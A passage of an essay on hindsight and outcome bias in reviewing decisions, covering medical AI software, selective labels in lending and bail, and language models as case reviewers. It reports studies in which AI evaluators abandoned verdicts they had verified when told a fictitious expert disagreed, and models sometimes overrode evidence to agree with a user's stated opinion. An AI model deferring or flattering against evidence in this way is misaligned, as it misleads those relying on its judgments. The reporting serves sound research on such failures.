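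Fear of being blamed for overriding the software could instead make people defer to it. Physicians can probably anticipate how harshly jurors judge someone who rejected a correct flag, since the medical students in Pezzo and Pezzo's study accurately predicted lay people's judgments.

In the earlier stroke example, 9 of the careful radiologist's 99 overrides were wrong. If he reported a possible bleed on all 99 scans, he would protect those 9 patients, but the other 90 could miss a drug they needed. That might still be the right policy, depending on how dangerous the drug is for the 9 and how much it helps the 90. A radiologist worried about a lawsuit would report the possible bleeds either way, because a patient who recovers badly without the drug is unlikely to trace the poor recovery to a false alarm.

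Evidence that people defer to software to avoid blame is lacking, and one result points the other way. In Ismagilova and Ploner's investment experiment, agents did not change how much they relied on the algorithm, although principals judged them largely by results. Delegating to the algorithm did not reduce the blame for a loss, so the agents had little reason to change. A radiologist has a stronger motive to defer if she expects jurors to forgive her for following the software and punish her for overriding it.

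## What many results show that a single case cannot

Jurors and supervisors usually judge one decision at a time, and one result is weak evidence of how well someone decided. But software applies the same rule to thousands of people, so a hospital that tracks their outcomes can calculate how often the rule fails. Retrospective review has this advantage over prior approval, which happens before there are any results to count, even if hindsight distorts how reviewers judge each case.

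### Measuring how often a rule fails

Suppose a hospital buys software to detect brain bleeds on scans, and the maker states that it misses 5% of bleeds. Repeat scans and the patients' later condition show that 500 patients had a bleed when the software read their scans. The software had missed 40 of these bleeds, or 8%.

If the true miss rate is 8%, the software has a 0.08 chance of missing any given bleed, and if the true rate is 5%, the chance is 0.05. A single miss is therefore only 1.6 times as probable under the higher rate. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance that the true rate was 8% and not 5% should raise that to 15%. For the whole set, we multiply one ratio for each of the 40 misses and one for each of the 460 bleeds that the software caught:

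1.6⁴⁰ × (0.92 / 0.95)⁴⁶⁰ ≈ 57

The same person should now put the chance at about 86%. This comparison slightly favors 8%, because that rate fits the count best. But the count is also about 11 times as likely under a true rate of 6% as under the stated rate, and about 17 times as likely under a rate of 10%. If the maker's figure were right for this hospital, the chance of the software missing 40 or more of 500 bleeds would be only about 3 in 1,000.

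Hindsight has little effect on the 8% figure, because the hospital can calculate it from who had a bleed and what the software reported. Nobody has to judge how visible a bleed was or whether a careful person would have seen it. Hindsight can still distort what people conclude from the figure. If a manager bought the software when the only available estimate was 5%, the later figure of 8% does not make that a bad decision. The software may still be worth keeping if radiologists working without it miss a larger share of bleeds.

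A hospital can learn some of this in advance by running the software on old scans whose results it already has. But that is also retrospective review, and the old scans may come from different machines or healthier patients. A radiologist who checked every scan the software cleared would have caught some of the 40 bleeds, but would not have known how many she had missed.

The software will miss more bleeds while the hospital gathers evidence about its miss rate. If the true rate is 8%, it takes on average about 370 patients with a bleed, 30 of whom the software misses, before the evidence favors 8% over 5% by 20 to 1. If the true rate is 20%, the evidence would favor 20% over 5% by the same ratio after only about 21 patients and four misses.

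Cases accumulate much more slowly in breast screening because cancer is rare. In the Swedish programme described in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, radiologists find about 6 cancers for every 1,000 women screened, and about 2 more emerge before the next screening. A clinic there would have to screen more than 60,000 women to collect 500 cases, and then wait up to two years for the last ones to emerge.

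When a clinic updates its software, its choice of which cancers to count can change its view of the update. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of one product. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which emerged after screening, the figure barely changed, from 45.0% to 44.5%. A clinic that counted only the cancers found at screening would conclude that the update had halved the software's misses.

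An overall rate can also hide where the errors are concentrated. Suppose 15 of the hospital's 40 missed bleeds came from one new scanner, which had scanned only 30 of the 500 patients. The software then misses half of the bleeds on that scanner and about 5.3% elsewhere, so the maker's figure was nearly right for the other machines. A reviewer looking at a single missed bleed would be unlikely to notice this. But a hospital that splits its results by scanner, shift, age group and so on will also find misleading patterns. On average, one in 20 such comparisons will look significant at the usual 5% level even when there is no real difference, so the hospital should check a suspicious pattern against new cases before acting on it.

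### The files that nobody opens

A count like this works only if the hospital includes the decisions that went well, but most reviews begin because someone came to harm. In the earlier example of a hospital department, 65 of 1,000 decisions ended in harm, and 20 of those were careless. If the department reviews only those 65 cases, it misses the other 80 careless decisions, which did not end in harm.

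Staff who read only the 65 files may think that about a third of the department's decisions are careless, when the true share is a tenth. They also can't tell what causes the harm. Even if the doctor was at the end of a long shift in 40 of the 65 cases, that would suggest that long shifts contribute only if a smaller share of the other 935 decisions came at the end of one.

Reading files at random would fix this, but it is inefficient. A random 65 files would contain only six or seven careless decisions, compared with 20 in the 65 harmful cases, so reviewing harmful cases works well for a department that only wants to find bad decisions. To estimate how common careless decisions are, it could read the 65 harmful cases and 65 drawn at random from the remaining 935. It should expect five or six careless decisions in the second batch, which scales up to about 80 among the 935. With so few files,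 the estimate would typically be off by about 30.

Unbeck, Schildmeijer and colleagues (2013), in *Is detection of adverse events affected by record review methodology?*, drew 350 admissions at random from the 3,701 at a Swedish orthopaedic department in 2009. Two teams, each using a different standard method, searched the records for harm caused by care. Between them they found 160 harmful events in 105 admissions, or 30% of the sample. Unbeck and colleagues had expected about 16%, based on earlier studies. The events included pressure sores and urinary problems that might never have led to a complaint.

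The count still depended on who reviewed the records. Before the teams compared their findings, one had 151 events and the other 99. The team that found more included an orthopaedic surgeon and a nurse who knew the department's records system. Random selection does not protect against hindsight either. The physicians knew that each of these patients had been harmed, and they judged 87% of the first team's events and 78% of the second team's preventable. Both teams were looking for harm, so they would not have counted a careless decision that hurt nobody.

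Some of those harmless decisions are near misses, in which only luck prevented a disaster. In Dillon and Tinsley (2008), *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, students and NASA staff rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager about as well after a near miss as after a success, but differently after a failure. In further experiments, people who knew of a near miss made riskier choices than people who didn't. Dillon and Tinsley conclude that a near miss makes a danger feel smaller without necessarily changing people's estimate of its probability.

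*The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (Schneier on Security, 2015) quotes the abstract of a paper by Catherine Tinsley, Robin Dillon and Matthew Cronin on why people are so often unprepared for known hazards such as hurricanes. People who see a near miss as a disaster that did not happen underestimate the danger and take more risks.

An uneventful result is some evidence of care, though weak, but a near miss usually comes with details that point the other way. If the software clears a scan with a bleed and a nurse happens to notice the patient's symptoms in time, the software has failed just as it would have if the patient had died. If a quarter of missed bleeds do lasting harm and the hospital counts only those, it will have about 10 misses to go on instead of 40, and the evidence for an 8% miss rate over a 5% one will shrink from 57:1 to less than 3:1.

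Reviews that start from harm are especially unfair to software that advises people. Lehner and Yeo (2025), in *When is using AI the rational choice?*, imagine a radiology service in which, for every 4,000 patients, software helps radiologists find 100 cancers they would have missed alone and leads them to miss 40 they would have found. They assume an 80% chance that a review uncovers a miss caused by the software, and a 1% chance that anyone notices when the software helped find a cancer. The service would then document 32 cases in which the software did harm and one in which it helped. The percentages are illustrative, but hospitals do review missed cancers and have little reason to review cancers that radiologists found on time.

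Lehner and Yeo also discuss Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors. According to a September 2023 report, its cars in San Francisco had 94% fewer at-fault accidents than human ride-hail drivers. About a week later, a human driver hit a pedestrian, pushing them into a Cruise car. The car stopped and then pulled over, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet. California withdrew the company's licence, and GM eventually gave up on robotaxis. Lehner and Yeo point out that the accident did not contradict the safety statistics.

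A single accident can still reveal a fault too rare to affect an average. A car that pulls over with a person underneath it will probably do so again in the same situation, so regulators had good reason to want that fixed whatever the overall accident rate was.

### Results that the decision prevents

Even an organization that reviews every case will lack some results, because some decisions prevent anyone from seeing what would have happened otherwise. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail until trial, nobody learns whether he would have come back to court. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels, a term from *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017).

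D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls advising a company that made small loans and wanted to know whether software could improve on its loan officers. The company could look up whether borrowers had repaid loans that an officer made and the software would have refused, but it had no repayment records for loans that an officer refused and the software would have made. It could therefore test whether the software was right to be stricter than its officers, but not whether it was right to be more generous.

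Blame follows the same pattern, because a loan officer who turns away a good borrower leaves no evidence of the mistake, whereas a bad loan leaves a default on file. Breast screening has less of this problem, because a woman who gets a wrong all-clear usually later learns she has cancer. But when screening finds a small cancer and surgeons remove it, nobody can tell whether it would ever have harmed the patient.

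Suppose a lender accepts 600 of 1,000 applicants, and 30 of the 600 default. If all 1,000 had received loans, between 30 and 430 would have defaulted, depending on how many of the 400 refused applicants would have done so. The lender could assume that refused applicants would have behaved like accepted ones with the same income and credit history. But a loan officer may have refused them for a reason the file doesn't mention, such as an evasive answer in the interview.

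*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a single estimate only if the records capture what matters in the decision, and otherwise gives a range. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) also gives ranges, which narrow as the assumptions get stronger. If the lender assumes that refused applicants are at least as risky as accepted ones but at most four times as risky, the range narrows to between 50 and 110 defaults.

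Finding out some of the missing results is more reliable. If the lender makes loans to 40 of the 400 refused applicants, chosen at random, and 6 default, its best estimate is 60 defaults among the 400 and 90 among all 1,000 applicants. With only 40 loans, the total could plausibly be from about 60 to 145. *Hidden Tails* (2026), which is about estimating the worst losses, proposes a way to choose which results to reveal so that the range narrows as much as possible for the money spent.

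*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and Alamgir, 2024) used results from a randomized trial that represented the whole population of borrowers to test ways of dealing with refused applicants. Training the lender's model on guesses about how refused applicants would have repaid helped only modestly. Correcting the way the lender evaluates its model was much more promising.

Tax authorities have the same difficulty, because they discover underpaid tax only on the returns they audit. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, found that the US Internal Revenue Service audits Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, although it doesn't observe their race. Procedurally Taxing's *Racial Disparities in IRS Audits* explains that the researchers looked for the causes with a model built on the agency's random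 research audits. The audits that the agency's algorithms chose could not have shown what the agency would have found on the returns the algorithms passed over.

Courts can't release defendants at random, but they often assign cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges are more lenient than others. Lakkaraju and colleagues use this in a method they call contraction. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, of whom 18 commit a crime before trial, and a strict judge releases 70 of 100, of whom 12 do. Researchers have the software pick the 20 riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to be jailed instead. If those 20 include 9 of the 18 who committed a crime, then 9 of the 70 people the software would have released committed a crime, compared with 12 of the strict judge's 70.

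Every result this calculation needs is on record because the lenient judge released all 90. The comparison is fair because random assignment gives the two judges similar defendants, but it can't test software that would release more people than the most lenient judge. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes a shortcut in which researchers assume that people whom several decision makers consistently reject would have done badly. This assumption builds any prejudice the decision makers share into the answer.

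Such methods can evaluate many overrides together. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. A reviewer almost certainly could not have established this from a single override, even one that ended in a crime.

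### Showing the advice at random

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, avoided some of these difficulties with an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin. An algorithm there scores the risk that someone under arrest will miss a court date or commit a new crime, and recommends either cash bail or release without a deposit. The judge saw the recommendation in about half of 1,891 cases, chosen at random.

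In an invented example, each half contains 1,000 people, and in each the same unknown number *M* would commit a crime if released without bail. Without the advice, the judge releases 700, and 140 of them commit a crime. With the advice, the judge releases 650, and 110 do. These wrong releases are on record, but the number of needless bails depends on *M*. Without the advice, the judge sets bail for 300 people, of whom *M* − 140 would have committed a crime, so 300 − (*M* − 140) = 440 − *M* of the bails are needless. With the advice, the figure is 350 − (*M* − 110) = 460 − *M*.

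Nobody knows *M*, but random assignment makes it about the same in both halves, so it cancels out when we subtract one half's results from the other's. We can therefore say that the advice prevented 30 wrong releases and caused 20 needless bails, even though we don't know how many needless bails there were in either half.

In the real data, the judge disagreed with the algorithm in 30% of cases without seeing its recommendation and in about 25% after seeing it. Seeing the recommendation made no significant difference to the accuracy of the judge's decisions.

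Comparing the judge with the algorithm acting alone is harder, because the algorithm decided no cases in the experiment. In 89 of the 943 cases that the judge decided without advice, the judge set bail and the algorithm would have recommended release. The judge was right in all 89 cases if everyone involved would have committed a crime after release, and wrong in all 89 if no one would have. The difference between the judge's and the algorithm's error rates could therefore fall anywhere in a range about 19 percentage points wide. Ben-Michael and colleagues narrowed that range by combining both halves of the experiment, and concluded that the algorithm alone would have set bail needlessly more often than the judge did.

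Most of the judges in Angelova and colleagues' study did worse than the algorithm, but both findings can be right. The algorithms and courts were different, and the Wisconsin experiment had only one judge, who may be better than most. The comparison also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. For missed court dates, Ben-Michael and colleagues' data favor the judge only if a needless bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a wrong release. Below that ratio, the data are inconclusive.

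Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, doubt that such an experiment shows what would happen if the judge always saw the advice. The Wisconsin judge saw it only for even-numbered cases, and a judge who wants to treat everyone alike may ignore a score that is missing half the time. Judges may also pay less attention to an algorithm as they see more of its warnings or mistakes. If so, the advice in one case affects later decisions, including those made without advice. Experimenters could vary the share of cases with advice from judge to judge, but they would need many judges.

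### A retrospective estimate and a randomized trial

A retrospective study and a large randomized trial have both examined the benefits of AI in breast screening. The retrospective study, *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, used the earlier screening images of 429 Swedish women with interval cancers. Software gave 143 of the images its highest score. Two radiologists judged that 96 of the 143 showed at least slight signs of the cancer. The software had marked the right place in 83 of those 96, so AI might have caught 19.3% of the interval cancers.

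In January 2026, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the trial's results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to screening with or without AI. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76), but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.41).

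| | Retrospective estimate | Randomized trial |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 429 with an interval cancer | 105,915 invited to screening and followed up |
| Software | Version 1.5, run on old images | Version 1.7, used during screening |
| Radiologists in the AI-supported reading | None | One for most images, two for those with the highest score |
| Comparison | Two radiologists without AI | Two radiologists without AI |
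| Result | 19.3% of interval cancers potentially caught | 12% fewer interval cancers |
| Range of uncertainty (95%) | 15.9% to 23.4% | 35% fewer to 18% more |

The trial doesn't refute the estimate, since a 19% reduction is well within the trial's range of uncertainty. Interval cancers are so rare that the 12% difference amounts to about 11 women. By a rough calculation, if AI prevented 19% of interval cancers, a trial of this size would have less than a one in three chance of finding a significant difference. It would need more than 400,000 women for an 80% chance.

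The narrower range of the retrospective estimate is misleading because it covers only chance in which women were sampled, not uncertainty about whether radiologists would have acted on the software's marks. They often would not have, since a tenth of all images get the highest score and the programme calls back only about 3% of women. If the software marked only enough images to match a 4% recall rate, the estimate would fall to 11.2%, and at 1% it would fall to 4.7%. The radiologists who judged the old images also knew that every woman had developed cancer, and one member of the research team worked for the software's maker. The published study describes the figure as only a theoretical estimate.

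The estimate could also count only gains, because every woman in it had a cancer that two radiologists had not detected, and the software could not do worse. The trial included women whose cancers two radiologists would have found but one radiologist with AI might miss. In the AI-supported group, images scored from 1 to 9 had one reader instead of two, so the trial measured the net effect of adding software and removing a reader. Interval cancers did not rise significantly, and the reading workload fell by 44%. To measure the software's help by itself, researchers would need a trial with two radiologists in both groups.

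The trial also showed how many more cancers screening found with AI, which a review of interval cancers could not. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Taken at face value, this means that most of the 1.4 extra cancers would not have been diagnosed before the next screening. They might have been found at that screening, years later, or never.

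The same review combined this trial with two other prospective studies of AI in screening and found a detection rate 13% higher with AI, but it advises against using the figure. In one of the other studies, AI replaced one of two radiologists, and in the other it helped a radiologist reading alone, so the 13% is not the effect of any single arrangement a clinic could adopt.

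## Language models as reviewers of past decisions

A hospital that reviews its good results as well as its bad ones has more files than its staff can read. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to write and answer questions, could read all 1,000 of a department's decisions instead of only the 65 that ended in harm. *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* (Boussina, Allison and Quintero, 2026) describes a randomized trial of a similar use. The trial tests whether near-real-time quality measurement by language models improves hospital care, as judged by a US government measure for treating sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Checking care against a fixed measure leaves less room for hindsight than judging whether the care was good.

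Language models learn from text that people wrote, including people who judged decisions by their results. A model may therefore be less neutral than it seems, even though it has no career to protect and, unlike the senior colleague at the screening clinic, has never worked with the radiologist. The file may also state the result or contain clues to it, and if the case was public, the model's training data may contain it.

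### Models that learn the result from the file

Early tests found hindsight bias in language models, but the amount varied widely. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases, using invented management decisions. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias, the average score for hindsight bias was 0.33, and every model scored above zero. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.17, while the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.53. The smallest model had the lowest score, 0.12, but it failed to choose an answer in a third of all the tests, so its score is not good evidence of sound judgment. Across all 30 biases, neither size nor general ability clearly predicted how biased a model was.

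Other results from that generation of models conflict. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Almeida and others that repeated an experiment on legal responsibility and found much larger hindsight effects in models than in people. But in Toubia and colleagues' data, the people simulated by a language model approved of the heart operation whether the patient lived or died.

*Hindsight bias in clinical temporal reasoning* (Misaki Matsuura and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a real case review by examining how a patient's later data affects a model's judgment. According to Nakayashiki's summary, judgments shifted when models had the complete timeline. Such a shift is a mistake only if it changes the model's judgment of what a doctor could have concluded from the earlier data, not just its judgment of what was wrong with the patient.

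Jhang (2026) separated these two things in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, using 90 short everyday situations, each with two possible consequences, and a separate session for every question. In the first version, the model saw only the situation and estimated the probability of a consequence. In the second, it learned that the consequence had happened, with an instruction to set this aside and estimate from the situation alone. In the third, it had to reconstruct the same estimate without the instruction to set the outcome aside. In the fourth, the model learned the outcome and answered how probable it was, so the right answer was 100%.

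Fischhoff's students had raised their estimates by about 9 points despite a similar instruction. The models that Jhang tested for this effect instead gave lower estimates when told to set the result aside than when they didn't know it, on average by at least 1.2 points for GPT-6.1 Sol, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, and 0.3 and 2.4 for Gemini 3.8 Flash at its low and high settings. Without the instruction, the estimates were 3.9 points higher for Sonnet 5.5 and 0.9 higher for Flash at the high setting.

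An estimate that is too low also misleads the reviewer, who will think a bad result was harder to foresee than it was and will excuse some careless decisions. But errors of a point or two would change few verdicts, and Jhang doesn't identify their cause.

The answer format sometimes affected the estimates more than the instruction did. When Jhang asked for five weighted estimates instead of one, the reconstructed estimates from Gemini 3.8 Flash at the high setting rose about 4 points relative to its foresight estimates. On the question where the right answer was 100%, the same format moved gpt-oss-120b almost 11 points further from it and Sonnet 5.5 about 4 points closer. A hospital can't treat a low hindsight score as a fixed property of a model, because a different answer format might change the score. The test situations came from a public collection that may be in the models' training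 data, and none included a patient or a decision to grade.

### Lessons drawn from bad luck

Reviews usually end with a lesson, which can carry a reviewer's mistake into future decisions. Nakayashiki tested this with AI agents, models that carry out tasks and store notes for their next attempt. The agents had two tools for each of 256 invented tasks, such as sending invoices. A log recorded at least 180 past runs of each tool. The better tool had succeeded in 80% to 93% of its runs and the worse one in 50% to 70%.

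A model read an account of a run in which the agent had sensibly picked the better tool, but the tool failed because of a temporary error. The model then wrote a lesson from the run. A fresh session of the same model received the log, the news of the failure and the lesson, and chose a tool for the next run. One failure should hardly affect this choice, since it lowers the success rate of a tool with 153 successes in 180 runs from 85% to 84.5%.

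Across 11 models, the fresh session chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time when it had the lesson written after the failure. The figure was 0.4% when the session had the same log and news of the failure but an irrelevant note instead of the lesson. It was also 0.4% with a lesson the model had written after a success. The lesson written after the failure added no facts to the log and the news, so it led the model to count one failure twice.

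Part of the lesson's effect may be defensible. The effect was about 4 percentage points in the half of the tasks where the log included a statement that failures were independent one-off events, and 18 points in the half where it did not. Without that statement, a recent failure could mean that the tool was still broken, so trying the other one was not clearly wrong. Lessons from a lucky success of the worse tool had almost no effect.

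Earlier bad luck affected the later judgments of six models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.7 and Mistral Large 4. The effect was small or absent in the three Claude 5.5 models and two GPT-6 models.

Nakayashiki had taken the instructions for writing lessons from an existing system, which used one set after successes and another after failures. The set for failures asked for concrete recovery procedures, so the model had to recommend something even if the decision was sound. A short addition telling the model to judge the decision by what the agent knew beforehand reduced the rate of bad choices from 11.6% to 7.5%. Using the same instruction after every run, and letting the model write that nothing needed to change, reduced it to 3.1%. Hospital reviews that must end with a recommendation may have a similar problem, though this experiment didn't involve hospitals or people.

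### Models that check the evidence and then defer

Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, gave four models tools to open records, run queries and test claims, and asked them to judge whether an AI agent had completed a computer task. They then added one false sentence to the instructions, saying that a domain expert had reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite verdict from the model's.

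That sentence overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that had been correct without it. In one case, the agent had moved 200 rows of data to a new database. The model confirmed that all 200 had arrived but still marked the agent's work as a failure. For the two Claude models in the study, 67% to 75% of the harmful reversals followed this pattern, in which the model investigated, reached the right conclusion and then sided with the expert. Those two models also reversed themselves more often when they investigated for longer. Brown and colleagues treat this as a sign that effort doesn't protect a model, but unclear cases may take longer to investigate and also be easier to reverse.

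Giving weight to an expert's opinion is reasonable when the evidence is unclear, but here the model already had evidence that settled the question. On four of the five sets of tasks, a false note of failure did more damage than a false note of success. This is a concern for retrospective review because the file on a missed cancer may contain a complaint, an incident form and a letter from the patient's expert, all written by people who knew the result and most suggesting fault. A model with access to every record in the hospital could confirm that the radiologist had followed the clinic's rule and still accept the letter's conclusion that the radiologist was at fault.

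### Running the same case with and without the result

The clinic can never find out what the senior colleague would have said about this radiologist if he had not known about the cancer. It can compare groups of reviewers, as Plaum and colleagues did with the Dutch physicians, but a difference between groups doesn't show whether one particular verdict was biased. With a model, the clinic can measure the effect in a single case by running the model on two texts that differ only in the fact that might bias it. Christian and Mazor (2026) make this point about models in general in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*.

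The clinic would give the model the file as it stood when the radiologist signed the all-clear, and ask how likely it is that she accepted the software's score without studying the image. In a separate session, it would ask the same question with a sentence about the cancer added to the file. A model's answer can vary from run to run, so the clinic should run each version many times and compare the averages.

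Suppose the average is 20% without the result and 55% with it, an outcome effect of 35 points. Some of that may be justified. In the earlier example, a missed cancer was about 1.7 times as probable if the radiologist had merely accepted the score. That likelihood ratio raises 20% to about 30%, so about 10 of the 35 points are fair and the other 25 are outcome bias. The clinic could then discard the model's second answer and use 30%, which also avoids counting the result twice.

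The two runs have to be separate sessions. Christian and Mazor asked GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model to make yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, and compared each answer with the answer to the same text without the person's race and gender. GPT-4.1's average gap was 3.85 in log-odds, enough to turn an even chance of "yes" into 98%. Telling the model to ignore race and gender increased the gap to 4.64, and asking what it would have decided without knowing them increased it to 9.24. These instructions partly reduced the overall tilt towards some groups but moved individual answers further from the answers given without that information. Showing the model, in the same conversation, a version of the text with race and gender removed did not solve the problem either.

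The successful method let the model send the cleaned text to a fresh copy of itself and read the copy's answer. The models mostly accepted that answer, but they sometimes overrode it to agree with a user's stated opinion. Christian and Mazor did not test the effect of knowing a result, and the newer models Jhang tested were much better at setting a result aside. A clinic that still runs the review blind doesn't have to rely on either finding.

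The same method could provide the experiment that the mock trials lack, at least for models. Thousands of runs would cost little, but they would measure one model's outcome bias, not that of jurors or physicians.

Some designs separate the information available at the time of a decision from later evidence within one review. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), on auditing clinical AI, judges each decision by the information available when it was made. A separate check has access to the later evidence but doesn't grade the quality of the care. It records, for example, when a system given the full record justifies an early decision with a test result that came later. The number of recorded cases is a minimum, because a model can use later evidence without mentioning it.

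### Results that stay in the file or the training data

Images, scores and log entries carry a time stamp, so they are easy to cut off at the moment of decision, but this is much harder with summaries written afterwards. In *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, Zhu, Li and Mao (2026) measured how much such text reveals. They asked four models to pick the main diagnosis for emergency admissions at an American hospital from a list of 50 groups. The table shows the average share of correct answers for the same 1,053 patients.

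| What the model read | Correct | Correct after deleting diagnosis names |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival record and earlier medical history | 25.4% | 21.4% |
| Summary of the patient's condition before admission, which a model wrote from the later notes | 39.7% | 36.1% |
| History section of the discharge summary | 45.3% | 41.7% |

Deleting the names of diagnoses lowered every figure but left the gaps as wide as before. The remaining clues were mostly descriptions of symptoms. A doctor who knows that a patient had bleeding in the gut will write down the black stools and may leave out the sore knee. Even with the diagnosis removed, such a history still points to it, so a review model will probably overestimate how obvious the diagnosis was when the patient arrived.

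The gap of about 20 points is an upper limit on the effect of hindsight. The hospital's data contained no notes that emergency doctors wrote when patients arrived, and those doctors may have asked about the same symptoms. The safest material for reviewers is what staff recorded before the decision, even if it is brief. If someone who knows the outcome shortens or rewrites the file, the run that leaves out the outcome is no longer blind.

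Cutting the outcome from a case file doesn't remove what a model learned about it in training. Any recent model asked about the Tempe crash has probably learned from many articles how it ended, so withholding the outcome would not make the run blind. Comparing that run with the informed run would make the outcome effect look smaller than it is, perhaps close to zero.

Telling a language model to forget what it knows is unreliable too. *ExAnte* (Liu, Wei and colleagues) found that models often relied on later knowledge even when the question set an explicit cutoff date. *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) cites a study in which models told to act as if they knew nothing past a certain date still showed a 52% performance gap from true ignorance.

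Most patients' cases never reach a model's training data, but information about the period does. Jia gave 15 models monthly snapshots of economic data that was public at the time and asked for predictions. Adding the date to a snapshot made all six of the 2026 models more pessimistic about crisis months relative to calm ones. When Jia used a false date, the pessimism tended to follow that date. Similarly, a model reviewing how a doctor treated a cough in January 2020 has information about the pandemic that the doctor lacked, even if it has none about the patient. Removing the date helps only if nothing else in the file reveals it.

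A model whose training ended before the decision avoids this problem. Jia estimated when each model's knowledge ended and found that this could be up to eight months before the date its maker reported, so relying on the maker's date would usually be cautious enough. But a hospital reviewing an old decision would need an old model, which is likely to be a worse judge of medicine. No capable model is old enough to review a decision from 2018, like those that led to the Tempe crash.

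## Ways to limit the distortion, and how well they work

The most direct remedy is not to tell the senior colleague about the cancer, because, unlike a language model, he can't judge the file afresh once he knows. The other remedies aim to help him judge well despite knowing the result, and are usually easier and less effective.

### Hiding the result

Any experiment that withholds the result from some reviewers also tests how well hiding it works. In the Dutch abdominal pain case, physicians who didn't know of the bad result were 40 percentage points less likely to give an unfavorable verdict, though some of that gap may have been justified.

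Semelka, Ryan and colleagues (2010), in *Objective Determination of Standard of Care*, tested blind review on a real lawsuit. Four expert witnesses for the plaintiff had named three spinal injuries that a radiologist did not report from a patient's CT scan after a major trauma. The researchers sent the scan, along with five others, to 31 radiologists who knew nothing about the lawsuit or what had happened to the patient. Nineteen reported one of the injuries, a fractured vertebra. None reported the other two, and the lawsuit rested on one of those. Carelessness does not explain the misses, since 30 of the 31 correctly read a similar trauma scan that had led to no lawsuit, according to the Spokane Journal of Business article *Study questions use of paid experts in malpractice cases*.

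None of the 31 blinded readers reported the injury at the center of the case. If 9% of all radiologists would have spotted it, there would be only about a 5% chance of that result, so the true share is probably below one in ten. The fractured vertebra is harder to judge, because 61% reported it. Blinded reading replaces argument about how visible a finding was with an estimate of how many radiologists would report it, but a court still has to decide how many must see it before missing it counts as negligence. The readers' fees were modest, at $100 each, or $3,100 in all.

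Blinding has to start before anyone approaches the reviewer. The MPL Association's *Bias in Radiology Litigation* points out that an expert who hears from a lawyer already knows the outcome was bad. The radiology news site AuntMinnie describes a start-up, Clear Review, whose system lets lawyers' experts read the disputed exam within a blinded group of exams. Lawyers may benefit from using blinded experts. *Mock Juror and Jury Assessment of Blinded Expert Witnesses* reports that jurors found experts more credible when the experts didn't know which side had hired them, though this is different from hiding which exam is in dispute.

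Jurors' trust in a neutral expert is harmful if the expert is wrong. Grenier, Lowe and colleagues (2015), in *The effects of independent expert recommendations on juror judgments of auditor negligence*, found that when an independent expert concluded that auditors had been negligent, whether the auditors had used a specialist no longer affected jurors' judgments. It still did when the expert cleared the auditors.

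Disguising a famous case can keep reviewers from recognizing it and recalling the result. *Coping with Hindsight Bias in the Field* (Gordon, 2014) describes an exercise in which trainee Israeli intelligence officers estimate the chance of an attack from reports much like those available before the surprise attack that began the 1973 Arab-Israeli war. The reports are changed only enough to hide where they came from. Year after year, the trainees fail to predict the attack, although Israelis widely regard the war as a gross intelligence failure. Gordon heard this from colleagues who had served in the intelligence corps, so there are no figures.

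Hiding the outcome from a reviewer doesn't fully remove its influence. Whoever prepares the file knows the result and may select what fits it, and the reviewer can guess that something went wrong because someone asked for a review. Gordon discusses a proposal by Jolls, Sunstein and Thaler to hide the decision as well, so that a reviewer who assumes there was harm can't tell which option led to it. Gordon objects that few real decisions come down to two options, though reading a screening mammogram does, since the radiologist either calls the woman back or sends the all-clear.

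Mixing in cases that ended well makes a reviewer's guess about the outcome less useful. It also provides the false-alarm rate that was needed in the Norwegian and Stockholm mammogram reviews. However, it takes more reading time. Semelka's radiologists each had to read six scans to give one useful opinion. Tests so far have used images, so it is only a reasonable guess that including cases that ended well would make reviewers of written records fairer too.

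### Recording a judgment before learning the result

A reviewer who will eventually need to know the outcome can write down a judgment before learning it. In Canadian Lawyer's *When radiologists get it wrong*, lawyers who represent patients recommend this. The expert reads the scan blind and only then receives the clinical context, so that he can say in court, "I reached this conclusion before I knew what happened". The reading is only partly blind, because the expert still knows that a lawyer sent the scan.

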